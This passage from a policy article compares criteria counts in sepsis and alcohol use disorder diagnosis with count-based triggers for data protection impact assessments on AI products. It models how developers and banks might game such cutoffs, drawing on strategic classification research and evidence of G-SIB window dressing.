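The results were worse still in a Chinese intensive care unit. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3*, studied 631 patients who had sepsis under the definition that replaced the SIRS rule. Of these, 14.7% had fewer than two SIRS signs. The number of SIRS signs predicted death with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.62 for age alone.

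One likely reason is that 87% of these patients had a fast heart rate, and a criterion that nearly everyone meets does little to distinguish between them. Similarly, every AI product meets the innovative technology criterion on the UK list, so that criterion can't separate dangerous AI products from harmless ones, though it may help to separate AI from older software.

### What replaced the count

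In 2016 a task force of 19 specialists dropped the SIRS rule from the definition of sepsis. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reported that they unanimously considered the rule unhelpful. Many hospital patients have the signs without ever developing an infection, and the Australian and New Zealand data showed that patients with severe infections could lack them. The signs may also be part of a healthy response to infection.

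The new definition requires life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. In practice, doctors look for a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from zero to four. The cutoff is still two, but SOFA points also reflect severity, whereas the SIRS rule adds one to the count whether a patient's temperature is 38.1°C or 41°C. A platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre of blood is worth two SOFA points, so serious trouble in one organ system can be enough to meet the cutoff.

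SOFA requires laboratory tests, so the task force also recommended a quicker check, called quick SOFA or qSOFA, for patients outside intensive care. qSOFA also counts criteria, and a patient meets it with at least two of three signs: a breathing rate of at least 22 breaths per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less, and an altered mental state.

Seymour, Liu and colleagues developed qSOFA from the records of 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania (*Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, 2016). Of its three signs, an altered mental state multiplied the odds of death by 4.3, fast breathing by 3.2 and low blood pressure by 2.6. The researchers still gave each sign one point, "favoring simplicity over accuracy".

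They then compared the scores in a separate half of the records. The table gives the AUC for predicting death in hospital among patients with suspected infection. The first row uses only what was known about the patients beforehand, and each later row adds one score.

| Information used | In intensive care | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and existing illnesses | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
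| The same, plus qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Outside intensive care, three signs with equal points did slightly better than the six-part SOFA score. A short count can therefore perform well if its designers choose the criteria by testing them against outcomes. The same three signs added much less in intensive care. Seymour and colleagues attribute this to treatments such as mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. These change the signs directly, so a normal reading no longer means the patient is safe.

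qSOFA has since lost support as a screening tool. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend SIRS or one of three early-warning scores over qSOFA when a hospital uses a single tool to screen for sepsis. The reason is that qSOFA is less sensitive, meaning that it misses more cases, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The count that specialists had rejected as a definition is thus among the tools they recommend for screening.

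In the original data, by contrast, qSOFA identified more of the patients who died. Outside intensive care, 70% of the Pennsylvania patients who died had at least two qSOFA signs, and 64% had at least two SIRS signs. The timing of the scores may partly explain the difference. The researchers used each patient's highest score from a three-day period around the first suspicion of infection, whereas a nurse screening a patient has only the readings taken so far.

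SOFA's cutoff has also had problems. In *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, Centner, Schoettler and colleagues (2020) followed 791 patients in a German intensive care unit, 369 of whom had an infection. A SOFA score of two or more flagged 99% of the infected patients and 88% of the others, while two or more SIRS signs flagged 90% and 78%. Yet among infected patients, SOFA predicted death better than SIRS, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.61. A score can therefore rank patients fairly well even when its cutoff is so low that it flags almost everyone.

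The definition's actual test, a rise of two points, was more selective, flagging 77% of infected and 58% of non-infected patients. But it missed cases, since 20% of the infected patients who did not meet it later died in hospital.

### Alcohol use disorder: two of 11 criteria

Psychiatrists also diagnose alcohol use disorder by counting criteria. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists 11 criteria and requires at least two within 12 months. Two or three criteria mean a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. Each criterion counts equally, whether it is drinking more than intended or having withdrawal symptoms.

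Miller, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Criteria for Identifying Individuals at High Risk of Progression*, tested this equal treatment with data on 15,928 people. They used 13,110 of them to find out which criteria indicate a more severe disorder. Their statistical method, item response theory, assumes that a single underlying severity lies behind all the answers. It then estimates how severe a person's disorder must be before that person has a 50% chance of meeting a given criterion. For six criteria, this point was at least two standard deviations above the average:

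- failing to meet major obligations at work, school or home;
- drinking despite a physical or psychological problem that alcohol probably causes or worsens;
- craving alcohol;
- giving up or cutting back important activities;
- withdrawal;
- spending a great deal of time on drinking or recovering from it.

Withdrawal affected 68.3% of people with a severe disorder and 4.2% of those with a mild or moderate one.

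The researchers then looked at the other 2,818 people, who were on average 16 years old when they joined the study and had interviews about every two years. Among those with a mild or moderate disorder, 33.4% of the people who met at least one of the six criteria later developed a severe disorder, compared with 12.9% of those who met none.

People in the first group also tended to meet more criteria, which explains part of this difference. After adjustment for the number of criteria met, people who met at least one of the six still progressed at 2.06 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.88). Two people with the same total can therefore face quite different risks, and a rule that records only the total can't distinguish them.

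The number of criteria met still helped predict severe disorder, which later developed in 4.2% of people who had met one criterion, 15.4% of those with a mild disorder and 37.2% of those with a moderate one. The study supports looking at which criteria a person meets as well as how many.

The study provides limited evidence about equal weighting. It recruited families with many alcohol-dependent members, so the results may differ in the general population. It also measured severity by counting the same 11 criteria, with six or more meaning a severe disorder, so it shows which criteria tend to come before others but not which cause the most harm.

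A regulator could run the same kind of analysis on completed DPIA checklists, without any data on harm, to find which of the nine criteria appear mainly in systems that meet many others. Those criteria would not necessarily be the most serious, because redundant criteria, such as scoring and automated refusal of credit, produce the same pattern.

### Same diagnosis, different problems

Critics of counting also object that it puts very different cases under one label. A diagnosis of alcohol use disorder requires at least two of 11 criteria, and 2,036 of the 2,048 possible combinations qualify. Two people with a moderate disorder can each meet five criteria and have none in common, though two people who each meet six must share at least one.

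Real patients vary less than the number of possible patterns suggests. A mild or moderate disorder can fit 1,012 patterns, and only 26 of them include none of the six more severe criteria. In the larger group that Miller and colleagues studied, 71% of the people with a mild or moderate disorder had one of those 26 patterns. The patterns that include a more severe criterion are individually rare.

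This variety matters more for a diagnosis than for a review trigger. A doctor may choose a treatment based on the diagnosis, so a label that covers unrelated problems can lead to the wrong treatment. A DPIA examines the particular system, whichever criteria triggered the review. An employer that monitors its staff and a highway operator that reads number plates can both reach the cutoff with two criteria and then study different risks. The variety becomes a problem if a regulator uses the total for something else, such as deciding which DPIAs to inspect first, because a system that meets four mild criteria would then come before one that meets two serious ones.

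### Counts as prompts for a closer look

The best medical argument for counting is that it is fast. A nurse can check the three qSOFA signs at the bedside within minutes, without a blood test, and can repeat the check as the patient's condition changes. The task force intended a positive result to prompt further tests, closer monitoring or treatment. It also warned that a patient who does not reach two points should still get any investigation or care the doctor thinks necessary. The Society of Critical Care Medicine likewise treats sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test should confirm or rule out.

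Some evidence suggests that such prompts help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies of systems that warn emergency staff about possible sepsis. The criteria varied, and several studies selected their patients by SIRS signs. Patients received antibiotics sooner where alert systems were used, and their risk of death was 19% lower. If 14 in every 100 patients would otherwise die, that would mean about 11 deaths instead of 14.

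Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, and many of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Australian and New Zealand records show that deaths from severe sepsis were falling anyway, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The benefit also depends on what staff do after an alert, however accurate the count is.

The DPIA rule is more like a screening test than a diagnosis, because reaching the cutoff leads to a closer review of the system rather than a ban. False alarms also do less harm than in medicine. Centner and colleagues point out that unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and help resistant bacteria spread. An unnecessary DPIA mainly wastes staff time.

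Missed cases are harder to correct under the DPIA rule than under the medical rules. A hospital patient with only one sign is still under the care of doctors and nurses, who can act on their own judgement, though that may or may not be better than a count. An AI product that meets only one criterion has no equivalent supervision.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Serious harm from AI products is probably much rarer than death in intensive care. Even among the patients that the SIRS rule excluded, more than 9% died in the last year of the study, so researchers had many deaths to analyse. If 1% of the AI products below a cutoff caused serious harm, a regulator would have to follow 1,000 of them to expect ten cases, which would be too few to compare nine criteria.

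The regulator would also need to know when harm had occurred. A hospital knows which of its patients have died, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her CV. DPIAs would not provide this information, because they mostly cover systems that reached the cutoff and describe expected risks, not what happened later. Medical records also have gaps. Taniguchi and colleagues left out 1,400 of 2,332 eligible patients because they could not determine how many signs those patients had, although they could at least find out who had died.

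An outcome that is easy to record may also be the wrong one to test criteria against. Researchers have tested sepsis criteria mainly against death, although many patients with sepsis survive and many others die of something else. Centner and colleagues estimated that the correlation between sepsis and death in hospital is only about 0.10 among infected patients. Among patients without an infection it must be zero, since they can't die of sepsis. Yet SOFA scores predicted death better in that group than among infected patients, which suggests SOFA measures how ill people are in general. Similarly, a regulator that tested its criteria against complaints or fines might learn which products attract complaints and miss those whose victims do not know they have been harmed.

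The most important difference is that patients don't usually choose their signs. A person's temperature doesn't fall because a committee has set a cutoff at 38°C, so a relationship measured in past patients is likely to hold for future ones. People can give misleading answers about their drinking, and hospitals sometimes respond to rules about payment or transplant priority. Singer and colleagues, for example, list coding that brings higher payments as one probable reason reported sepsis has increased in some countries. But these responses mostly change the records or the treatment, and a doctor can still find the infection.

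A developer has far more control over the features that a trigger counts. It can read the nine criteria before it designs the product, then drop or redescribe a feature so that only one criterion is ticked. The result may resemble the breathing rate of a patient on a ventilator in intensive care, which looks normal even though the patient is still in danger.

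## Which systems will be changed to escape a count?

A developer that knows the criteria can compare the cost of a review with the cost of changing its system to fall below the cutoff. A simple model of this comparison predicts which systems developers will change, which criteria those systems will stop meeting, and how well the count will still indicate risk.

### The cost of escape

Suppose a system meets c criteria, which is at or above the cutoff k for review. The review would cost the developer R in staff time, fees and delay. To avoid it, the developer has to bring the count down to k − 1 by removing c − k + 1 criteria. Each removal has its own cost, which may come from rebuilding part of the product, giving up some sales, or paying a lawyer to reword a description. The developer picks the cheapest removals and goes ahead if together they cost less than R.

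In this example, a system meets criteria A, B and C, which cost 1, 2 and 10 to remove, and a review costs 5. The unit might be thousands of euros.

| Cutoff | Number to remove | Cheapest removal | Cost of escape | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | A, B and C | 13 | Accept the review |
| Two | 2 | A and B | 3 | Remove A and B, keep C |
| Three | 1 | A | 1 | Remove A, keep B and C |

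With a cutoff of two, the developer spends 3 to save 5 and keeps C. It does not consider how dangerous each criterion is. C may well be the most dangerous of the three, because a feature is often expensive to remove when the product depends on it. For example, a product that predicts illness depends on health data.

If the regulator raises the cutoff to three, avoiding review costs the developer only 1. Each time the cutoff rises by one, the developer no longer has to make the most expensive removal on its list. Lowering the cutoff by one requires another removal, which costs at least as much as any of the others.

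The developer's choice also depends on the cost of the review. If that cost fell from 5 to 2, the developer would accept a review at a cutoff of two criteria. A regulator that makes each review more demanding may therefore find more problems per review but fail to review some of the systems it most wants to examine.

Strategic classification, the theory of how people respond to published decision rules, starts from the same comparison. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and "Contestant" sees the rule and may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he changes his features if he can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury succeeds when its decision is the correct one for Contestant's original features, so the model treats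 every change as gaming.

### Crowding just below the cutoff

Suppose a market has 800 systems, with 100 for each of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C. The costs are the same as before, and the cutoff is two criteria. Suppose also that the share of systems that are high-risk is 0% among those that meet no criteria, 5% among those that meet one, 20% among those that meet two and 50% among those that meet all three. Every system at or above the cutoff can be changed to fall below it at a cost of 3 or less, so its developer makes the change. For the last two columns, suppose that these changes don't affect how dangerous the systems are.

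| Criteria met | Systems before the rule | High-risk | Systems after the rule | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One | 300 | 15 | 700 | 125 |
| Two | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The systems cluster just below the cutoff, which economists call bunching. A developer stops after removing one criterion because removing another would cost money and save nothing. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. People for whom reaching the threshold is worth the effort move exactly to it by changing the feature that adds the most points for the least effort, and everyone else stays where they are.

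The criteria that firms can most easily avoid meeting lose their meaning first. The number of systems that meet A falls from 400 to 100 and the number that meet B falls from 400 to 200, while 400 still meet C. Hardt and colleagues give an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school well, but if a school selected on it, parents would soon buy an attic full of unread books.

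The count also becomes a worse guide to risk. A system that meets one criterion had a 5% chance of being high-risk before the rule and has an 18% chance afterwards. The rule triggers no reviews, so it misses all 125 high-risk systems.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The example supports a narrower claim, because criterion C still picks out the same systems as before.

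*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why gaming is hard to correct for. People differ in their ability to game a figure, so a good one may reflect merit or skill at gaming, and a decision-maker can't fix this by subtracting the same amount from everyone's figure. The more a decision depends on the figure, the more people game it and the less informative it becomes. Frankel and Kartik prove that, when the decision varies in proportion to the data, the decision-maker should commit in advance to reacting less strongly than the data would justify. A cutoff instead makes the decision react sharply near the threshold, where a single criterion can determine whether a system gets a full review or none.

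Real developers differ in the same way. If some have higher removal costs or worse legal advice than others, their systems will stay above the cutoff and go to review. The reviewed systems will then be a mix of dangerous ones and ones that were expensive to change.

In simulations, gaming can make a rule much less accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats a spam detection test from Hardt and colleagues in which half the messages were spam, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A rule that ignored gaming was right 81% of the time on unaltered messages, but only about 54% of the time once senders could respond. A rule that anticipated the response was right about 80% of the time. The researchers calculated the responses from assumptions about how hard it is to change a message, so the figures show what could happen if senders behaved as the model predicts.

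### When two criteria rest on one fact

So far, the model has included a separate cost for avoiding each criterion. If two criteria are redundant, the developer's cost is instead that of changing the fact behind them. Suppose that A and B both rest on the fact that software makes the final decision. If the developer can redescribe the software as advisory at a cost of 1, neither criterion is met, and escaping the count costs 1 instead of 3.

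The result is different if the developer can remove the fact only by changing the product, for example by paying people to make the decisions. That change would cost 8, while a review would cost 5. Removing C instead would not help, because A and B alone still reach the cutoff. The developer therefore accepts the review, so the overlap makes the rule harder to evade.

Overlap doesn't always make it harder for a developer to escape the count, since one new sentence in the product description can change several answers at once. A and B are equally correlated whether the fact they share is easy or hard to remove, so a regulator can't tell which case it has from data on which systems meet which criteria.

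Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a favourable version of this effect. A student gets marks for a test and for homework. An hour of study adds two points to each, while an hour of cheating adds three points to only one. Cheating is the quicker way to raise either mark alone, but matching the gains from an hour of study takes 80 minutes of cheating, 40 on each. A teacher who weights the two marks correctly can therefore make study the better choice. In a count, the advantage goes to any action that removes several criteria at once, whether it changes the product or only the developer's description of it.

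### Stricter cutoffs and who pays for them

If developers can shed criteria, a regulator might respond with a stricter cutoff, and the theory supports this under certain assumptions. Hardt and colleagues assume that costs are "separable", meaning that each set of features has a cost, and a person who changes sets spends the difference if the new one costs more and nothing if it costs less. The best rule then ranks people by the cost of their features and sets the cutoff to allow for what they can spend.

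Shrivastava and colleagues instead add up a separate cost for each feature, as the escape model does. They assume that a person's chance of deserving acceptance rises with a weighted sum of the features. If changes are purely cosmetic, the bar should rise by the most points anyone could afford to add. The stricter rule then makes no more mistakes than the original would have made if nobody had changed anything.

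Developers want a low count, so the equivalent step for a trigger is to lower the cutoff. If the regulator in the 800-system example lowers it from two to one, developers whose systems meet C can no longer escape review, because removing C alone costs 10. The rule sends those 400 systems to review, including 95 of the 125 high-risk ones. If no developer had changed a system, the original cutoff of two would also have sent 400 systems to review, including 110 high-risk ones.

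The stricter cutoff recovers most of the loss, but the 300 systems that meet only A, only B or both can still escape for 3 or less. A bar on a continuous scale can rise by whatever amount is needed, but a count has few steps and its cutoff can't go below one.

Lowering the cutoff also affects developers whose systems were low-risk from the start. In the example, 285 such systems meet one criterion. Their developers could ignore a cutoff of two, but at a cutoff of one they must either pay for a review or remove a feature. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that any gain in accuracy from a stricter bar likewise makes acceptance more expensive for people who deserve it, provided that improving one's apparent standing costs more the further one moves and worsening it is free. They argue that institutions should often choose a bar between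 the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy.

These results depend heavily on how much it costs to change a system's features. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule close to the best possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Separable costs avoid this difficulty, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) considers them unrealistic because they imply that, for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other is free in at least one direction.

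Accuracy can also be the wrong aim. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) models people who choose whether to comply with a standard and a decision-maker who sees only an imperfect signal of their choice. A decision-maker who cares only about classifying people correctly may do best by rewarding those with worse signals, because this discourages compliance and can leave a more uniform population that is easier to classify. By the same logic, a regulator that judged its trigger only by the share of systems sorted correctly could prefer a market in which nearly every system is dangerous. Other aims avoid this result, such as requiring that a minimum share of those rewarded have complied.

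### Gaming or improvement?

The escape model does not distinguish gaming from a real reduction in risk, because the developer saves the cost of a review either way. Sometimes the regulator wants developers to change a system so that it no longer meets a criterion. If a fitness app stops collecting health data it did not need, nobody can leak or misuse those data, and the lower count is correct. But the risk remains if the app instead infers its users' illnesses from their shopping and calls the result a "lifestyle score" to avoid the health data criterion.

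In the 800-system example, developers changed 400 systems so that they met only one criterion. If the changes were cosmetic, 110 of these systems are still high-risk. If the changes reduced their risk to that of other systems with one criterion, 20 are, and the rule has reduced the number of high-risk systems by 90 without any reviews. The counts are the same in both cases, so bunching shows that developers responded to the cutoff, but a regulator has to examine the systems to learn whether developers were gaming the rule.

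A count can also discourage useful features. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a concern that a child-welfare tool that treats past use of public services as a sign of risk may lead families to avoid food stamps or public housing. Similarly, a hospital that stops combining its records with a pharmacy's would meet one fewer criterion, but it might no longer notice when two doctors prescribe drugs that are dangerous together.

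Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a scoring rule can encourage the kind of effort its designer wants only if people can't do as well or better on every measured feature with less effort of another kind. If any rule that rewards higher features can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. Their theorem assumes that the designer knows how effort affects the features, and it covers scores that keep rising, not a single cutoff. But the argument about substitution also applies to cutoffs. If rewording removes the same criteria as redesign and costs less, developers will reword wherever the cutoff is set.

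A regulator can make false claims less attractive by checking them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models this by adding an expected penalty to each false claim, equal to the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that follows. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential, which lowers her payoff by 0.6, or overstate her assets, which lowers it by 0.2. Getting caught leaves her 2 worse off than acceptance would. With a 5% chance of detection, lying lowers her expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she lies. With a 40% chance, it lowers her expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so she earns the credential. How easily people can game a feature therefore depends on the checks as well as on the feature.

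In the escape model, suppose that a developer removes A and B with a false description. A 10% chance of a penalty of 30 would raise the expected cost of escape from 3 to 6, which is more than the cost of review. The penalty only deters descriptions that are false or legally untenable, because a developer that has found a lawful wording doesn't face it.

The checks also have to cover every easy way to escape a count, since a developer that can no longer make one claim may make another. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which claims to check to deter the most gaming is NP-hard when people have different but overlapping ways to game the criteria and total checking is capped. The problem becomes tractable if the inspector can buy more checks at a set price.

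In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the passing threshold choose easy manipulation that may fail over harder improvement that will succeed. This suggests that gaming a count is most likely for systems that exceed the limit by one criterion, because rewording a single answer is enough to escape review.

Repeated decisions may favour real improvement over gaming. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of tests that become gradually harder and bring larger rewards. Gaming takes less effort on any one test, but real improvement partly carries over to the next. With suitable steps between the tests, a person who always improves does better in the long run than one who always games. A single yes-or-no trigger has no such steps. A developer that has really stopped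 using health data still benefits when it releases its next version, but so does one that can reuse a description that worked before.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers know the rule and their own costs and always choose the cheapest option, as is standard in the field. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the research, notes that most papers assume people respond optimally, but that in reality people seldom have full information about a decision rule. It also describes work showing that standard methods can be fragile when people don't respond optimally.

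*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions by allowing that people may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another. Developers face this problem with vague criteria such as "large scale" or "innovative". A cautious developer might change its system to avoid one more criterion than necessary, in case an authority disagrees with its count, while an overconfident one might avoid too few. Systems would then spread out below the cutoff, with some still above it, and the bunching would be harder to see.

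A developer may also want the review. A completed DPIA can reassure customers and may help in court. If these benefits are worth 4 to the developer in the first example, the review has a net cost of 1, so the developer has no reason to spend 3 to avoid it. Reputation can have the same effect, because a firm may lose far more than it saved if customers catch it rewording its product to avoid scrutiny. These incentives are probably strongest for well-known firms that sell to banks or hospitals, and weakest for small firms that sell to the public and expect little attention.

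Developers have more reason to escape a review if it may force them to fix a problem, which is more likely when the product is dangerous. Suppose the paperwork costs 2 and a forced redesign costs 20. If a dangerous product has a 50% chance of needing the redesign and a harmless one has a 5% chance, the expected cost of a review is 12 for the dangerous product and 3 for the harmless one. If escaping costs 4, only the developer of the dangerous product will do it. A trigger can therefore miss the systems it was meant to catch even when most developers accept their reviews.

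The model also has the developer pay for the review, although under the GDPR the customer often does. A developer pays once to remove a criterion, but the change may save every customer a DPIA. If a DPIA would cost each of 100 customers 5, the change saves them 500 in total. The developer could then profit from removing even criterion C, provided customers would pay more for a product that needs no review. This incentive is weaker when the criteria depend on how each customer uses the product, because the developer cannot change how many people a customer monitors or whether those people are children.

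Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI regulation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers firms that know more than the regulator and use that advantage. It derives mathematical conditions under which a regulation, including one based on a threshold, can be enforced "without sacrificing the market". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) catalogues ways in which firms might avoid categories in the EU AI Act. One is to stay below the Act's threshold for training computation by training a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). The small model can keep some of the larger one's abilities, so its training computation may understate its risk.

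## How have banks and hospitals responded to cutoffs?

The escape model predicts that organisations near a cutoff will look for an easy way to get past it. This is hard to test on AI products under the GDPR, because firms do not have to publish their counts or send them to anyone. But banks and transplant hospitals report detailed figures under rules with known cutoffs, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after a rule change.

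### How the bank score works

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed a score to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). These are the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system. They must hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

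The rule uses a weighted score instead of a count. The score combines 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Each category makes up 20% of the total. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 3% of the sample's derivatives scores 300 on that indicator, which has a weight of 6.67% and so adds 20 points to the bank's total.

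The total places the bank in a band, which determines how much extra capital it must hold. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other holdings adjusted for risk.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

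The lower end of each band works as a cutoff. If a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets moves from 229 points to 230, it needs another €2.5 billion of capital.

Most of the indicators record the bank's position only on the last day of its financial year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, calculated that year-end figures determined nearly 87% of the score under the version of the method used until 2021. Because a bank knows the date in advance, it can shrink in December, report a low score and grow back in January. Regulators call this window dressing. It is a form of gaming because the bank is as important as before for the rest of the year.

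Banks can easily cut over-the-counter derivatives and repos for a short time. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, such as those on interest rates, that banks make directly with each other or with customers instead of on an exchange. Repos are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities. According to *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), derivatives have their own indicator and also contribute to five others, while repos contribute to several. One temporary cut can therefore lower several parts of a bank's score, just as one change to an AI product can mean it no longer meets several overlapping criteria.

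### Did the cutoffs cause the year-end dip?

Banks also do less business at the end of the year for other reasons. Customers may want to hold cash or close their own positions, and some taxes and deposit insurance contributions depend on year-end figures. A dip in December alone therefore doesn't show that banks are gaming the score.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated these causes by comparing banks with different incentives. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions that accounted for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Fifteen of the banks were usually within 40 points below a cutoff, so a small reduction could keep them out of a higher band. The other 55 were usually above a cutoff or far from one, so they had less to gain. If the extra capital requirements, which began to apply in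 2016, caused window dressing, the 15 banks should have started cutting their scores more than the others around then.

The data fit this prediction. Before 2016, derivatives at both groups fell by about 5% at year-end compared with the quarters before and after. The dip then stayed about the same at the 55 banks, but at the other 15 it grew to more than 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in 2020 and 2021.

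After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, the researchers found that being just below a cutoff added 8 percentage points to the year-end dip. The 15 banks held derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion, so Naylor and colleagues attribute a fall of about €30 trillion, around half of the total year-end contraction, to the G-SIB rules. The 8-point estimate fell to 6 points when they included only banks with more than €400 billion in assets, and rose to 11 points when they included only those with more than €800 billion.

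The euro figure is less certain than the difference between the groups. The paper's printed formula adds a bank's fall from the previous quarter to its recovery in the next one, without halving the sum. A bank whose derivatives were 10% below both neighbouring quarters would therefore count as having a 20% dip. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the true fall was closer to €15 trillion.

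The design rules out many other explanations. A tax or holiday effect could produce the same pattern only if it mainly affected banks just below a cutoff and began at about the same time as the capital requirements. The two groups did not differ significantly in any year from 2011 to 2015. The other banks' dip also did not shrink after 2016, which suggests that they weren't taking over the business the 15 banks gave up.

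The evidence is weaker for the last two years and for repos. In 2020 and 2021, the adjusted difference was about 5 points and no longer statistically significant. Naylor and colleagues suggest this is partly because the groups were fixed, and by 2021 fewer of the 15 banks were still just below a cutoff. For repos, the estimated effect was larger, at 13 points, but only marginally significant.

The banks' behaviour only partly matched the simple escape model. Those that cut the most ended up just below a cutoff, as the model predicts, but they seemed to aim for a safety margin instead of stopping right at the edge. A bank can't calculate its score exactly in advance because the score depends on what every other bank reports, so a margin helps protect it from unexpectedly landing above the cutoff.

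Banks just above a cutoff cut much less, although many needed only a small reduction to drop a band. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors to move them back up. Supervisors may override the score, and the conditions for moving a bank down are stricter than those for moving it up.

The size of the saving also mattered. Some banks face a separate national capital requirement as well as the G-SIB one, and only the higher of the two applies. Banks whose national requirement was higher would have saved nothing by lowering their G-SIB score, and on average they lowered it less.

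### Banks that avoided designation

Naylor and colleagues showed that the cutoffs changed what banks did, but they did not show how often a bank escaped a requirement as a result. Garcia and colleagues studied this question in the European Union, using supervisory reports from late 2014 to early 2020. They estimated what each bank's score would have been at the end of other quarters and compared it with the score the bank reported at year-end.

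Up to 13 banks would have faced higher capital requirements without the year-end dip. Three would have joined the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and the other ten would have moved up a band in at least one year. Together, they avoided more than €31 billion in capital requirements, an average of about €2.4 billion each. Six banks dropped into a lower band at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were back in the higher one by the end of the next quarter.

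The average G-SIB lowered its score by nearly 20 points at year-end, a fifth of a band's width, and some lowered theirs by more than 70. Smaller banks also lowered their scores, but by only about 5 points on average.

These are estimates, because the scores depend partly on banks outside the EU, for which the researchers had only year-end data. Under four other assumptions about those banks, 11 to 13 EU banks would still have moved up. When the researchers also estimated the year-end scores instead of using the reported ones, the number fell to nine under their main assumption and five under the least favourable. Garcia and colleagues accept that taxes, fees and customers' choices may explain part of the dip. But even if a bank did not intend the dip, its capital requirement is lower than its usual activity would justify.

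Window dressing by one bank raises its competitors' scores, because each score is a share of a total that shrinks when any bank reports less. The Basel Committee pointed this out in a consultation document. Counting rules for AI don't have this effect. If one developer changes its product to meet fewer criteria and escape review, its competitors' counts stay the same, though those competitors may lose customers to a product that needs no review.

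### From one day to an average

An obvious remedy is to measure banks on more than one day. Suppose a bank holds 100 units of derivatives for 360 days and cuts them to 80 for the last five days of the year. It would report 80 units if the regulator used the year-end figure, but about 99.7 if the regulator used the daily average.

| Measurement | Reported units |
|---|---|
| Last day of the year | 80 |
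| Average of four quarter-ends | 95 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 98.3 |
| Average of all days | 99.7 |

The bank can still game an average of quarter-end figures by repeating the five-day cut at the end of every quarter. It would report 80 again while cutting its business for only 20 days a year. Under a daily average, it could report 80 only by averaging 20% smaller over the whole year, which is the kind of change the rule is meant to encourage.

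Earlier rules provide some evidence that using averages reduces window dressing. Another bank rule, the leverage ratio, limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. EU banks could calculate it from their quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Aldasoro and others, who found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues cite an older study of US banks by Allen and Saunders, in which a move towards quarterly averages removed much of the window dressing of capital ratios.

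In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed calculating G-SIB scores from averages over the year. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Committee preferred daily averages, and the change would take effect no earlier than 1 January 2027.

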